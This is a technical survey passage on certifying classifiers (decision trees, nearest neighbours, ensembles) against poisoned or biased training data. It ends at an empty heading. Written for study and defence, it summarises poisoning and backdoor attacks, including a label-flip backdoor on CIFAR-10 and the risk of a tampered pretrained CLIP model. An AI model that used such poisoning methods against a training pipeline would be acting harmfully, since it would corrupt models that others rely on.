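# Certifying classifiers against poisoned or biased training data

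## What a certificate about training data guarantees

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph, or "grant" or "refuse" to a loan application. A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rule from a training set, a collection of examples that each pair some features (pixel values, an applicant's income and age) with a label. If some of those examples are wrong, the rule may be wrong too. The classifier's owner often cannot tell which examples are wrong, because the data came from crowd workers, customers or strangers' websites. Certification methods prove, without identifying the bad examples, that a prediction would have been the same whichever examples were bad, provided there were no more than a stated number of them.

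Two simple learning algorithms can illustrate most of the ideas. A *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier just stores the training set and, for each new input, finds the *k* stored examples closest to it. Each neighbour counts as one vote for its label, and the label with the most votes is the prediction. If *k* is 5 and the neighbours' labels are cat, cat, cat, dog and dog, the prediction is cat, and changing one cat label to dog would change the prediction to dog.

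A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features, such as whether an income exceeds some amount. The input ends up in a leaf and receives the most common label among the training examples that reached the same leaf. The learning algorithm picks the tests one at a time from the top, each time choosing whichever best separates the labels. Changing a few training examples can therefore change the top test, which may change everything below it.

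### What can happen to the data

*Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) lists four things an attacker with a budget of *b* might do: add up to *b* examples, remove up to *b*, flip the labels of up to *b* without changing their features, or replace up to *b* with any others. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) also considers a weaker attacker, who may alter a limited number of examples and shift each feature by at most a small amount ε, for example by laying a faint pattern over a photograph.

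Data can have the same flaws without an attacker. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, mention a survey that skips low-income neighbourhoods, which leaves records missing, and managers who consistently give women lower performance scores, which amounts to label flipping. A dataset may also contain surplus examples because someone collected too much data about men.

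Poisoning is deliberate manipulation of the training data, while dataset bias is systematic error that nobody planted. The distinction affects how large a budget is plausible, but it matters much less for the proof. If a prediction stays the same under any ten label flips, it does so whether a saboteur or a prejudiced manager flipped the labels.

A backdoor attack is poisoning meant to make a model misbehave only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker in the corner of an image. The attacker can do this without planting training images that show the trigger. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) reports an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, that changes only the labels. Flipping 3% of them installs a backdoor that works on 99.7% of the test images with the trigger and lowers accuracy on clean ones by about three percentage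 points. So a defender can't tell from the attacker's aim whether to allow for changes to images, labels or both.

A certificate about training data can also cover a backdoor attack if it is computed for the input with the trigger added. It then guarantees that the poisoned model and the clean model give that triggered input the same label. That label is correct only if the clean model classifies the triggered input correctly. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states the assumption that an attacker who adds the trigger to test inputs without poisoning any training data must fail.

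### The set of possible datasets

A proof requires an exact definition of the set of possible datasets. This set contains every training set that could be the true one, given the data in hand and the kind and amount of manipulation allowed. If the data in hand, *D*, may already be faulty, Meyer and colleagues' definitions for planted, missing and mislabelled records and Sosnin and colleagues' small feature changes give the following sets.

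| What may be wrong with *D* | The true dataset could be |
|---|---|
| Up to *k* examples are fake | *D* with any *k* or fewer examples taken out |
| Up to *m* records are missing | *D* with any *m* or fewer records added |
| Up to *l* labels are wrong | *D* with any *l* or fewer labels changed |
| Up to *n* examples have altered features | *D* with any *n* or fewer examples shifted, each feature by at most ε |

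The set in each row includes *D* itself, because it is possible that nothing went wrong. Rows can also be combined, and restricting a row to one group, such as allowing wrong labels only among women, makes its set smaller.

Now write $A(D, x)$ for the label that input $x$ receives after algorithm $A$ has trained on $D$, and $\mathcal{B}(D)$ for the set of possible datasets. The prediction for $x$ is pointwise robust when

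$$A(D', x) = A(D, x) \quad \text{for every } D' \in \mathcal{B}(D).$$

A certificate is a proof of this statement for one input $x$ only. The proof must cover the whole training process, since each $D'$ may produce a different model. This makes the statement harder to prove than the more familiar kind of robustness, where the model stays fixed and only the test input varies.

Many authors instead define a certificate as a number. *Run-Off Election* (2023), for example, defines it as any provable lower bound on the number of training examples an attacker must alter to change the prediction. If the bound for an image is nine, altering eight examples cannot change its prediction.

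The definition assumes that the same data always lead to the same prediction. Nearest neighbours and decision trees meet this condition if they break ties by a fixed rule. Neural networks normally do not, because training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) makes training deterministic by sorting the examples beforehand and fixing the random seed. Sosnin and colleagues likewise give guarantees for one particular set of starting weights and order of the data.

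The guarantee also depends on the true dataset being in the set, which mathematics alone cannot ensure. If an employer allows for ten unfair ratings and there were thirty, the proof is still valid but does not apply to the employer's actual situation. Meyer and colleagues state that they do not try to establish whether the user's assumptions about the bias are correct, or whether their framework can represent every bias that occurs in practice.

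### Why retraining fails

The obvious way to check robustness is to train a model on every possible dataset and compare the answers. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, use a toy example to show where this leads. They take thirteen numbers, each with the label white or black, and a tree with a single test. The best test is whether a number is at most 10. Nine of the examples pass it, seven white and two black, so the tree labels the input 5 as white. Suppose that an attacker may have planted up to two of the thirteen examples. There is one dataset with nothing removed, there are 13 with one example removed, and there are 78 with two removed:

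$$1 + \binom{13}{1} + \binom{13}{2} = 1 + 13 + 78 = 92.$$

Training 92 tiny trees is easy. But with 1,000 examples, of which up to ten may be fake, there are about 10<sup>23</sup> possible datasets, and a computer that trained a million trees a second would need billions of years to cover them. Label flips raise the same problem. Meyer and colleagues count more than 10<sup>23</sup> possible datasets when up to 1% of 1,000 women may have received a wrong negative label. If records are missing and a feature can take any real value, the set of possible datasets is infinite, so a computer cannot enumerate it.

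Testing a random sample of the datasets can disprove robustness if even one of them changes the prediction, but it cannot prove robustness, because an untested dataset might still change the prediction.

Several of the methods that do work rest on abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification in which one runs an algorithm on a compact description of many inputs at once, so that the result covers every real outcome. The simplest description of an uncertain number is an interval, and the algorithm's arithmetic then becomes arithmetic on intervals. For addition the rule is

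$$[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c,\; b + d].$$

In the example with thirteen numbers, the test at 10 remains a best one no matter which examples are removed, up to a limit of two. Among the examples that pass the test, the share of white ones is initially 7/9. It falls to 5/7 if two white examples are removed and rises to 1 if both black ones are. The interval [5/7, 1] therefore covers all 92 possible training sets. Because the whole interval lies above one half, the prediction is white in every case, and we can establish this without training 92 trees. Drews and colleagues extend this idea to a complete tree-learning algorithm.

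Intervals can be wider than the true range of values, as the same example shows. The share of black examples lies in [0, 2/7]. Adding it to the share of white ones by the rule gives [5/7, 9/7], although the two shares always add up to 1, because the rule doesn't account for one share falling when the other rises. Over a long computation this extra width accumulates, and the final interval may include values on both sides of one half even though no possible dataset changes the prediction.

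Slack of this kind can prevent a method from certifying a robust prediction, but it cannot produce a false certificate. A method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that manipulation within the budget could change, and complete if it certifies every robust prediction. Drews and colleagues' method is sound but incomplete, as are most of the others. Soundness is essential because a certificate from an unsound method would not be a guarantee. Completeness is harder to achieve because it takes a lot of computation. Sosnin and colleagues present the first method that is both sound and complete for models trained by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters by which neural networks learn. They write the manipulation of the data, every training step and the final test as one optimization problem and solve it exactly, which so far works only for small models.

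When an incomplete method fails to certify a prediction, the result is inconclusive. The prediction may be fragile, or the bounds may be too loose. Meyer and colleagues tried to settle some of these cases by changing records at random and retraining. They found datasets that overturned some of the uncertified predictions, but they could neither certify nor falsify many others.

### Clean data or suspect data

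Drews and colleagues start from a suspect training set whose clean version is unknown. Their set of possible datasets contains every training set that the attacker could have altered to produce the suspect one. Others, such as Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, start from a clean training set and consider every poisoned version that an attacker could make of it.

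If an attacker can only insert examples, certifying data that may already be poisoned requires a different proof from certifying clean data against a future attack. For suspect data, the proof must cover every smaller dataset made by removing up to *n* examples. There are finitely many of these, and they contain only examples already in the data. For clean data, the proof must cover every larger dataset made by adding up to *n* examples, which can be anything.

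The difference disappears if one measures change symmetrically. Levine and Feizi use the symmetric difference, which counts the examples that appear in one dataset but not in the other:

$$d(D, D') = |(D \setminus D') \cup (D' \setminus D)|.$$

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) observe in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that the distance between training sets *D* and *D′* is the smallest number of insertions and removals that turns *D* into *D′*, and that it is the same in the other direction. Suppose a certificate shows that the prediction is the same for every dataset within distance *n* of the one in hand. The certificate then covers every poisoned version that at most *n* insertions and removals could produce from clean data, and it also covers the clean original if the data in hand have already been poisoned within that limit.

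The owner of suspect data has to compute the certificate from that same data. Suppose that a prediction made from the clean data would survive any ten changes, and that an attacker makes six. The prediction stays the same, but only four further changes to the poisoned data are sure to be harmless. A certificate for four changes does not cover the clean data, which is six changes away, so an attacker can make a certificate too weak to be useful without changing the prediction. But an attacker cannot produce a false certificate if the method is sound on every dataset, including those that an attacker has shaped. With such a method, if the owner obtains a certificate for at least as many changes as were actually made, the prediction equals the one that clean data would have given. Gao and colleagues call a learner with this property a universal certifying learner, and distinguish it from one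 whose certificates hold only on some training sets.

Symmetric measures also differ in how they count an altered example. Levine and Feizi use the symmetric difference, which counts it as two changes because the old version is removed and a new one is added. Jia and colleagues use a measure that counts it as one. "Robust to ten changes" therefore means five altered images for Levine and Feizi and ten for Jia and colleagues, so anyone comparing published results has to convert them to the same measure first.

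### Certain or probable, existing learner or new one

Some certificates hold outright and others only with high probability. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) deals with attackers who distort training images and leave the labels alone, and it limits the total distortion across all images. The guarantee is that

$$\Pr\big[A(D', x) = A(D, x)\big] > 1 - \alpha,$$

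where *D′* is any dataset within that limit and α is a small chance of error. Probabilistic guarantees usually come from methods that add randomness on purpose, for instance by training many models on random subsets of the data.

Wang and colleagues compare such random-subset methods, at an error rate α of 0.1%, with a deterministic method that has no error rate. They point out that the 0.1% applies to a test set of fixed size. A classifier in use keeps receiving new inputs, so the total error grows. This matters little for a published comparison on a fixed set of images, but it is a real drawback for a system that issues certificates every day for years.

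Methods also differ in what they certify. Meyer and colleagues determine which predictions of an existing decision-tree algorithm are robust, without changing the algorithm. Levine and Feizi replace the learner with one that is easier to analyse. They divide the training set into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote, so that a single planted example can affect only one vote. Replacing the learner often gives much stronger certificates, and it makes them available for neural networks, which are hard to analyse directly. But the certificate then applies only to the new learner. If a bank uses a single decision tree because its staff can read it, a proof about a hundred voting models gives no assurance about that tree. Nearest-neighbour classifiers avoid this trade-off because they already classify by vote.

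### Certified and correct

None of the definitions above depends on the correct label. A certified prediction is one that the allowed manipulation cannot change, so it can still be wrong. Meyer and colleagues warn that their tool may certify that a model will always give the wrong answer for some input. A weaker definition would require the certificate to hold only where the prediction is correct. Gao and colleagues consider this definition but reject it, arguing that a learner usually does not know whether its prediction is correct and that the known methods provide the stronger guarantee anyway.

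Published results therefore come in two currencies. The certification rate is the share of test inputs whose prediction is certified, right or wrong. Certified accuracy is a guaranteed lower bound on test accuracy under any manipulation within the budget. Jia and colleagues start from the worst case itself, the lowest accuracy that any attacker with a budget of *e* changes can bring about:

$$\mathrm{CA}(e) = \min_{D' \text{ within } e \text{ of } D} \; \frac{\text{number of test inputs that } A \text{ labels correctly after training on } D'}{\text{number of test inputs}}.$$

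The usual lower bound on the number of test predictions that stay correct under a poisoning attack is the number that are both correct and certified. This bound can be too low, because an attacker who can alter enough training data to overturn either of two predictions may not be able to overturn both at once.

The share of a classifier's predictions that can be certified can be much higher than its accuracy. Meyer and colleagues train a decision tree with a single test on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and it reaches 64% accuracy. They certify 89.0% of its test predictions against missing records equal to 0.05% of the training set, or about two people. Even if every correct prediction were certified, a quarter of all test predictions would be certified and wrong.

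### From average loss to single predictions

Early work on certifying defences against poisoning bounded a model's average loss, a measure of how badly its predictions miss the correct labels, rather than certifying single predictions. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how far an attacker could raise this loss by adding training examples. Their defender discards outliers, such as points too far from the centre of their class, and then fits a classifier to the rest. Their upper bound is approximate and assumes that loss on the training data is close to loss on test data and that discarding outliers does little to the clean examples. For an idealized defender who knows the true class centres, they certified that 30% of added poison could not push the error above 7% on images of handwritten ones and sevens, or above 10% on photographs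 of dogs and fish. The attacks they tried raised the error to at most 4%. On IMDB film reviews, however, 3% of poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, as any real defender must, 30% of poison raised the error on the handwritten digits to 40%. Later, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) found that a small fraction of poisoned data is often enough to attack a classifier behind such filters. Even a perfect bound on average loss would not have protected any particular person or image, since an attacker can make the model misclassify one input while barely changing the average. According to Gao and colleagues, certification of single predictions began in 2020, when Rosenfeld and colleagues certified, for individual inputs, how many training labels would have to change before the prediction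 did.

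## Nearest neighbours: counting the votes an attacker can change

A *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier decides by vote, and simple arithmetic gives how far an attacker can shift that vote. Jia and colleagues used this arithmetic to certify the classifier without changing how it learns. Certificates based on how a learner itself works are uncommon. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) lists only three kinds of learner that already had them: decision trees, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier.

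### What one poisoned example can do

Suppose the owner fixes *k* before looking at the data. For a given test input, let $s_a$ be the number of votes for the winning label *a* and $s_b$ the number for the runner-up *b*. If an attacker adds a training example close enough to the test input, it joins the list of *k* neighbours and displaces the farthest one. Removing a neighbour brings in the next nearest example. Relabelling a neighbour changes its vote, and altering an example's features can at most move it onto or off the list. Each of these changes replaces at most one vote, and an example that stays off the list throughout has no effect.

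The difference $s_a - s_b$ is the vote margin. The worst replacement takes a vote from *a* and gives it to *b*, which narrows the margin by two. After *e* poisoned examples, the new counts (marked with a star) therefore satisfy

$$s_a^* - s_b^* \;\ge\; s_a - s_b - 2e.$$

Label *a* is sure to win as long as the right-hand side is positive. It also wins when the right-hand side is zero, provided that a tie between the two labels goes to *a*. Let *t* be 1 if ties favour *a* and 0 if they favour *b*. The largest number of poisoned examples that the prediction is sure to survive is then

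$$e^* = \left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b + t}{2} \right\rceil - 1.$$

Labels other than *b* need no separate treatment. They start with no more votes than *b*, so an attacker who promotes one of them needs at least as many changes.

If *k* = 5,000 and 3,100 neighbours vote for cat, 1,500 for dog and 400 for other labels, the margin is 1,600. Replacing 800 cat votes with dog votes would bring both labels to 2,300. The formula gives ⌈1,601/2⌉ − 1 = 800 examples if ties go to cat, and ⌈1,600/2⌉ − 1 = 799 if they go to dog.

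An attacker who can relabel training examples can reach this limit. Relabelling 801 of the cat neighbours as dogs leaves 2,299 votes for cat and 2,301 for dog. The formula is therefore complete as well as sound against an attacker who can alter any examples. It is conservative against one who can only remove examples, because it counts every cat removed as replaced by a dog. The examples just beyond the 5,000th neighbour may well have the same mix of labels as those inside, 62% cats and 30% dogs. Removing 800 cats would then leave about 2,800 votes for cat and 1,740 for dog, and overturning the prediction would take about 2,350 removals.

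The formula also shows why Jia and colleagues use such a large *k*. Even a unanimous vote has a margin of only *k*, so the certificate can never exceed about half of *k*, and a classifier that uses a single neighbour gets no certificate. However, a large *k* gives a vote to examples that have little in common with the test input. In their experiments, smaller values of *k* gave higher accuracy on clean data, but certified accuracy fell faster as the manipulation budget grew.

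### Why ties in distance need a fixed order

The argument assumes that only the attacker's changes alter the list of neighbours. Ties in distance can break this assumption. When several training examples are equally far from the test input and only some fit on the list, nearest-neighbour software usually picks among them at random. Two runs on identical data could then produce different lists, so comparing the lists before and after an attack would not show which changes the attacker caused.

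Jia and colleagues replace the randomness with a fixed ranking of the training examples that decides every tie. They require that the order of any two clean examples not depend on the poisoned ones. Without this condition, the software could shuffle 100 examples tied for the last 50 places using a seed computed from the size of the training set. One extra example anywhere in the data would then change the seed and could replace all 50 voters. To meet the condition, Jia and colleagues suggest sorting the examples by a cryptographic hash of their features and label, which is a practically unique number. In their experiments, they use each example's position in the dataset. The labels also need a fixed order, which determines *t*.

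### One budget for many test inputs

The usual lower bound on certified accuracy assumes that the attacker can use the whole budget on every test input. Jia and colleagues improve this bound for the radius-nearest-neighbour classifier, a close relative of *k*-nearest neighbours in which every training example within a fixed distance *r* of the test input has a vote. The formula for $e^*$ still holds, but a new example no longer displaces an old one, so the winning label loses votes only if the attacker removes or alters examples that voted for it.

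Consider a group of test images to which the classifier gives different labels, and an attacker who may alter *e* training examples. Altering an example amounts to removing the old version and adding a new one. The proof is generous about the additions and lets each test image receive *e* new votes for its own runner-up, although one planted example could rarely be close to all the images. The removals are what the attacker has to divide up. Taking a 3 out of the training set costs label 3 a vote, but it does nothing to the votes for label 7 on an image that the classifier reads as a 7. With all *e* additions counted, overturning image *i* still requires at least

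$$e_i = \max(s_{a_i} - s_{b_i} - e + t_i,\; 0)$$

removals, and the removals for all the overturned images can add up to no more than *e*.

Suppose the budget is 1,000 and the classifier correctly labels three images as 3, 7 and 9, with margins of 1,400, 1,500 and 1,600 and ties going against the winner. None of the predictions can be certified individually, since even the largest margin guarantees survival of only 799 changes. But overturning them takes 400, 500 and 600 removals respectively, or 1,500 in all. The attacker can overturn at most two, so at least a third of the predictions remain correct. This bound guarantees a level of accuracy on a test set, but it doesn't identify which predictions survive, so it offers no guarantee to the user of any one prediction.

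The same reasoning fails for a fixed *k*, because a planted example can push out a neighbour that voted for the winner. The winner can then lose votes even if the attacker removes no training examples, and a single planted example can cause this for several test images at once.

The images in a group must have different predicted labels, so a ten-class problem allows at most ten images per group. To form the groups, Jia and colleagues first set aside the images that already have an individual certificate. They also set aside images that the classifier gets wrong anyway or whose predictions *e* additions alone could overturn, because these would waste places in a group. They then build each group from the remaining image with the largest margin for each label. This gave better bounds than random grouping.

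Vartanian, Rosenbaum and Alfeld (2023) proved in *Training-Time Attacks against k-Nearest Neighbors* that it is NP-hard to find the planted examples that change the most predictions in a chosen set. No efficient general algorithm is therefore known, even when *k* is 1 and the attacker plants a single example. In that case, the planted example becomes a target's nearest neighbour if it falls within a certain ball around the target. The best place for it is where the most balls overlap, which is very hard to find in many dimensions. A conservative bound, like the one from Jia and colleagues, avoids this search.

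### Results on digits and photographs

Jia and colleagues tested their certificates on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They used a fixed procedure called a histogram of oriented gradients to summarize the directions of the edges in each part of an image, and compared these summaries rather than raw pixels. The distance between two images was the sum of the absolute differences between their summaries. They set *k* to 5,000 on both datasets, and *r* to 4 on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

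Jia and colleagues compared nearest neighbours with two ensembles that also decide by vote. Levine and Feizi's ensemble trains each classifier on a separate part of the data, while bagging trains each of 1,000 classifiers on a random sample. Each of these methods can trade accuracy for robustness, so Jia and colleagues adjusted *r* and the ensembles' settings until all the methods had similar accuracy on clean data.

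With 1,000 poisoned images on MNIST, or 1.7% of the training set, radius neighbours had a certified accuracy 22.9% higher than bagging and 40.8% higher than Levine and Feizi's method. This is partly because an altered example changes only one vote among neighbours. It can change two votes in Levine and Feizi's ensemble, because the old version leaves one part of the data and the new version may enter another. In bagging, it can affect every classifier whose sample includes it.

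Joint certification accounted for another part of the lead. At the same budget of 1,000, it raised the certified accuracy of radius neighbours by 15.1% over certifying each image separately. That gain comes from a tighter proof about the same classifier. Bagging and the ensemble of Levine and Feizi had only individual certificates, so some of their deficit may reflect looser proofs rather than greater vulnerability to attack.

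For backdoor attacks, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner of the test image, 5 pixels wide on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy was about the same as for ordinary poisoning because the square did not change the label a clean classifier gave.

Photographs are harder than digits, because two pictures of cats may have few edges in common. When *k* is 5,000, the vote includes as many images as a whole CIFAR-10 class contains, so it can be lopsided only if the features place most of a class close together. Jia and colleagues therefore tried features from CLIP, a neural network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. With 500 poisoned training images, 1% of CIFAR-10, CLIP features raised the certified accuracy of *k*-nearest neighbours by 43.0%.

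This result assumes that CLIP is clean. The manipulation budget covers only changes to the 50,000 labelled photographs, not to the 400 million pairs CLIP was trained on. Someone who had tampered with those pairs might shift every photograph in feature space and so change any number of votes. Jia and colleagues avoided this assumption in their main comparison by using the edge recipe, because a pre-trained model may be poisoned, but their largest improvement depends on it.

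Good features do not help much when labelled examples are scarce. With ten labelled images per class, the winner has at most ten votes, and the formula cannot certify more than five changes. For this setting, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, replace the vote with a score for each class. They measure the distances from the test image to the class's examples, discard the largest and smallest, and average the rest. They then combine this average with the distance to CLIP's encoding of the class name, which poisoned images cannot alter. On a five-class version of CIFAR with ten labelled images per class, their clean accuracy was 98%, against 80% for nearest neighbours and 88% for FCert, an earlier method that trims distances but ignores the class names. They also extended joint certification to this kind of classifier. With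 four poisoned examples shared among all the test images, they certified an accuracy of 94%, against 37% for FCert. They assume the attacker knows everything about the model, including CLIP, but can alter only the labelled examples.

### When the data choose *k*

People usually choose *k* by cross-validation, which splits the training set into, say, ten parts and predicts the labels in each part from the other nine. They repeat this for every candidate *k* and keep the one with the fewest errors. Li, Wang and Wang (2022), in *Verifying the Robustness of KNNs against Data-Poisoning Attacks*, point out that this gives poisoned data a second way to change a prediction. A poisoned example can enter the list of neighbours, which they call direct influence. It can also change the cross-validation errors and hence *k*, which they call indirect influence. An example can have indirect influence however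 far it is from the test input.

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a test input are all stars and the next four are all triangles. With *k* = 3 the prediction is star by three votes to none, and the formula certifies it against one poisoned example. But if *k* = 7 does almost as well in cross-validation, one planted example in a distant corner of the data may be enough for cross-validation to select *k* = 7 instead. The classifier then counts three stars and four triangles and predicts triangle, although the attacker has stayed within the certified budget. Li, Wang and Wang (2023) call the approach of Jia and colleagues unsound for this reason in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*.

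Whether the charge is fair depends on what counts as the learning algorithm. The theorem assumes that *k* does not depend on the training data, and it is correct under that assumption. The guarantee no longer holds if an owner chooses *k* by cross-validation on suspect data and then treats it as fixed in the formula. An owner can avoid the problem by fixing *k* beforehand or by choosing it with data that no attacker could have reached. The same applies to the radius *r*, which Jia and colleagues tuned to match a target accuracy on clean data. If an owner has only the suspect data and wants the best *k* for them, the proof has to account for how *k* is chosen.

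The 2022 method does this for an attacker who may have planted up to *n* of the training examples, so it has to cover every removal of up to *n* of them. Li and colleagues first find the lowest and highest possible cross-validation error for each candidate *k*. For each held-out example that the classifier gets right, they check whether removing neighbours with the correct label could make the prediction wrong. For each one it gets wrong, they check whether removing neighbours with other labels could make it right.

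Suppose the error lies between 4% and 6% for *k* = 3, between 5% and 8% for *k* = 5, and between 7% and 10% for *k* = 9. The error for *k* = 3 never exceeds 6%, so *k* = 9, with an error of at least 7%, can't be the best choice, but *k* = 5 could be. The method certifies a prediction if *n* removals can't change it for any *k* that could be the best choice, and all of these *k* give the same label. Ruling out values of *k* this way also works for flipped labels, with different bounds.

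Li and colleagues compared their method's answers with those from retraining on every possible dataset, which is feasible only for tiny problems. On Iris, a set of flower measurements with 135 training examples, the two agreed on 93.3% of the test flowers when one or two examples might be fake. With two possible fakes, retraining took 4,770 seconds and the new method took one second. On Digits, with 1,617 small images of numerals and one possible fake, they agreed on 96.1% of the test images. The method also handles full-sized datasets, taking 16 minutes on MNIST and 25 minutes on CIFAR-10.

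### Searching for a counterexample

The 2022 method can show that a prediction is robust but not that it isn't, so a prediction it fails to certify may still be robust. Li and colleagues' 2023 method tries to settle the question by searching for a set of examples whose removal changes the prediction. It runs in stages, starting with the test that needs the least computation.

The quick test skips cross-validation and checks every candidate *k*. For each one, it takes the *k* + *n* nearest neighbours, deletes *n* that carry the leading label, and checks that the label still leads among the remaining *k*. These deletions are the worst case for that label. The test also requires every candidate *k* to give the same label. If both conditions hold, the attacker can't have changed the prediction, either directly or by influencing the choice of *k*. Suppose the candidates are 1 and 3, up to two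 examples may be fake, and the five nearest neighbours are all stars. Whichever two stars are fake, only stars can vote. The formula of Jia and colleagues certifies nothing at *k* = 1, because it must allow for an attacker who relabels the nearest star. The quick test considers only removals, so it can count the stars further out.

Predictions that fail the quick test go on to a narrowing step. For each candidate *k*, a binary search finds *m*, the smallest number of removals near the test input that could change the majority. Binary search works here because if *m* removals are enough, any larger number is too. With *n* = 180 it takes 8 checks. Every counterexample for that *k* must remove at least *m* of the *k* + *n* nearest neighbours, so the search for counterexamples can skip sets that remove fewer.

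The last stage takes the remaining sets one at a time, deletes the examples in the set, chooses *k* again by cross-validation and repeats the prediction. If the label changes, the prediction is falsified, and the deleted examples are the evidence. If none of the sets changes the label, the prediction is certified. Given unlimited time, the procedure would be sound and complete. Li and colleagues stopped it after 30 minutes per test input and counted the unfinished cases as undecided.

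Repeating cross-validation for every set of removals would be far too slow, since choosing *k* once for MNIST can take half an hour. Li and colleagues run it in full only on the original data and record which examples were misclassified. For each set, they recompute only the predictions that could have changed, which are those for examples that had a deleted point among their neighbours and fail the quick test.

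With two possible fakes in Iris, retraining on every possible dataset showed that 14 of the 15 test predictions were robust and one was not, taking an average of 3,086 seconds each. The new method reached the same 15 answers in 5 seconds each, while the 2022 method certified 13 and Jia and colleagues' formula certified none. On Digits with one possible fake, exhaustive retraining did not finish within two hours for 179 of the 180 test images. The new method certified the predictions for those 179 and showed that the last one was not robust, taking about 3 seconds per image.

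For larger budgets there is no exhaustive answer to compare with, but every certified or falsified case is conclusive. Besides the datasets already mentioned, Li and colleagues used HAR (smartphone sensor readings labelled with the wearer's activity) and Letter (printed letters described by 16 features). The table gives percentages of test inputs.

| Dataset | Training examples | Possible fakes | Certified by Jia and colleagues' formula | Certified, 2022 method | Certified, 2023 method | Falsified, 2023 method |
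|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 135 | 3 | 0 | 73.3 | 86.6 | 6.7 |
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 0 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 19.0 |
| HAR | 9,784 | 97 | 0 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 26.8 |
| Letter | 18,999 | 190 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 94.4 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 150 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 64.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the 2023 method decided 100% of the cases, against 36.0% for the 2022 method and 10.0% for the formula. Both methods certified the same 36.0% of predictions as robust, and the 2023 method also showed that the remaining 64.0% were fragile. On every dataset except Iris, the gain over the 2022 method came almost entirely from falsification. This is still useful to an owner, who learns which training examples a fragile prediction depends on and can check them.

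The new method is much slower than the two older ones, which need about a second per test input. It averaged 47 seconds on MNIST and 558 on CIFAR-10. At that rate, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would take a single processor core about two months.

The formula's column contains zeros because a certificate for 190 changes requires a margin of at least 380 votes, which is impossible when cross-validation picks a *k* below 380. The formula also allows for insertions, relabelling and altered features, while the other two methods allow only for removals. The table therefore tests the formula on a narrower task than Jia and colleagues designed it for, and with a *k* they would not have chosen. Still, an owner worried only about planted examples gets more from the other two methods, which were built for that case.

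Letter has the lowest share of robust predictions, although its budget is only 1% of the data. It has 26 classes, averaging about 730 training examples each. An attacker with that budget can remove 190 examples, which is a quarter of one letter's class and can include everything close to the test input. For nearest neighbours, the budget's size relative to a class matters more than its size relative to the whole dataset.

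### Missing values

Some training sets have missing values, such as a customer's unknown age. In *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information*, Karlaš, Li and colleagues (2020) study when a prediction stays the same however the missing values are filled in. They give each incomplete record a list of candidate versions and assume its label is correct. The possible datasets are all the combinations of these candidates, with no limit on how many records may vary. With 1,000 incomplete records and five candidates for each, there are 5<sup>1,000</sup> possible datasets.

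If there are only two labels and *k* is fixed, checking two of these datasets is enough. The first contains the version of each triangle record that is most similar to the test input and the version of each star record that is least similar. No other dataset is more favourable to triangle, so if the classifier predicts star here, it predicts star for all of them. The second dataset reverses the roles of the two labels to test whether any dataset could lead to star. The answer is exact, and the work grows in proportion to the total number of candidates.

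The shortcut does not work with three or more labels. A label can then win with less than half the votes if the other labels split the rest, and the dataset that gives it the most votes may also concentrate the remaining votes on one other label. Karlaš and colleagues instead sort all the candidates by similarity and count how many datasets produce each label, which takes longer but is still feasible.

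Other kinds of flawed data can be much harder to certify against. *Certifiable Robustness for Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Fan and Koutris, 2022) studies records that contradict one another, for example by giving the same product two different brands. It shows that an efficient algorithm exists for some sets of consistency rules that the data must obey. For all other sets, the problem is coNP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

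Karlaš and colleagues use their counts to decide which records a person should clean first. They pick the record whose correction should do most to settle the predictions on a validation set, and they stop once further cleaning could not change any of those predictions. They tried this with *k* = 3 on four datasets of about 3,000 to 8,200 records. On one of these, a catalogue of baby products with missing brands and other details, filling each gap with an average or the most common value gave 58.9% accuracy, and the true values gave 66.8%. Cleaning 64% of the incomplete records, chosen this way, closed 99% of that difference. On another dataset, cleaning 15% closed the difference completely.

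The guarantee holds only if the true value is among the candidates. For a missing number, Karlaš and colleagues used the column's minimum, maximum, mean and two quartiles as candidates. A real age or price will often be none of these, and in their experiments the simulated cleaner chose the candidate closest to the true value.

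## Nearest neighbours: certifying fair treatment when labels are biased

When training labels record past human decisions, a classifier can treat someone unfairly because it gives weight to their gender or race, or because the labels it learned from were themselves unfair. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) addresses both problems together for *k*-nearest-neighbour classifiers. Its method certifies that a person's predicted label would stay the same if their gender or race were different, even if up to *n* of the training labels are wrong.

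### Three properties and their combination

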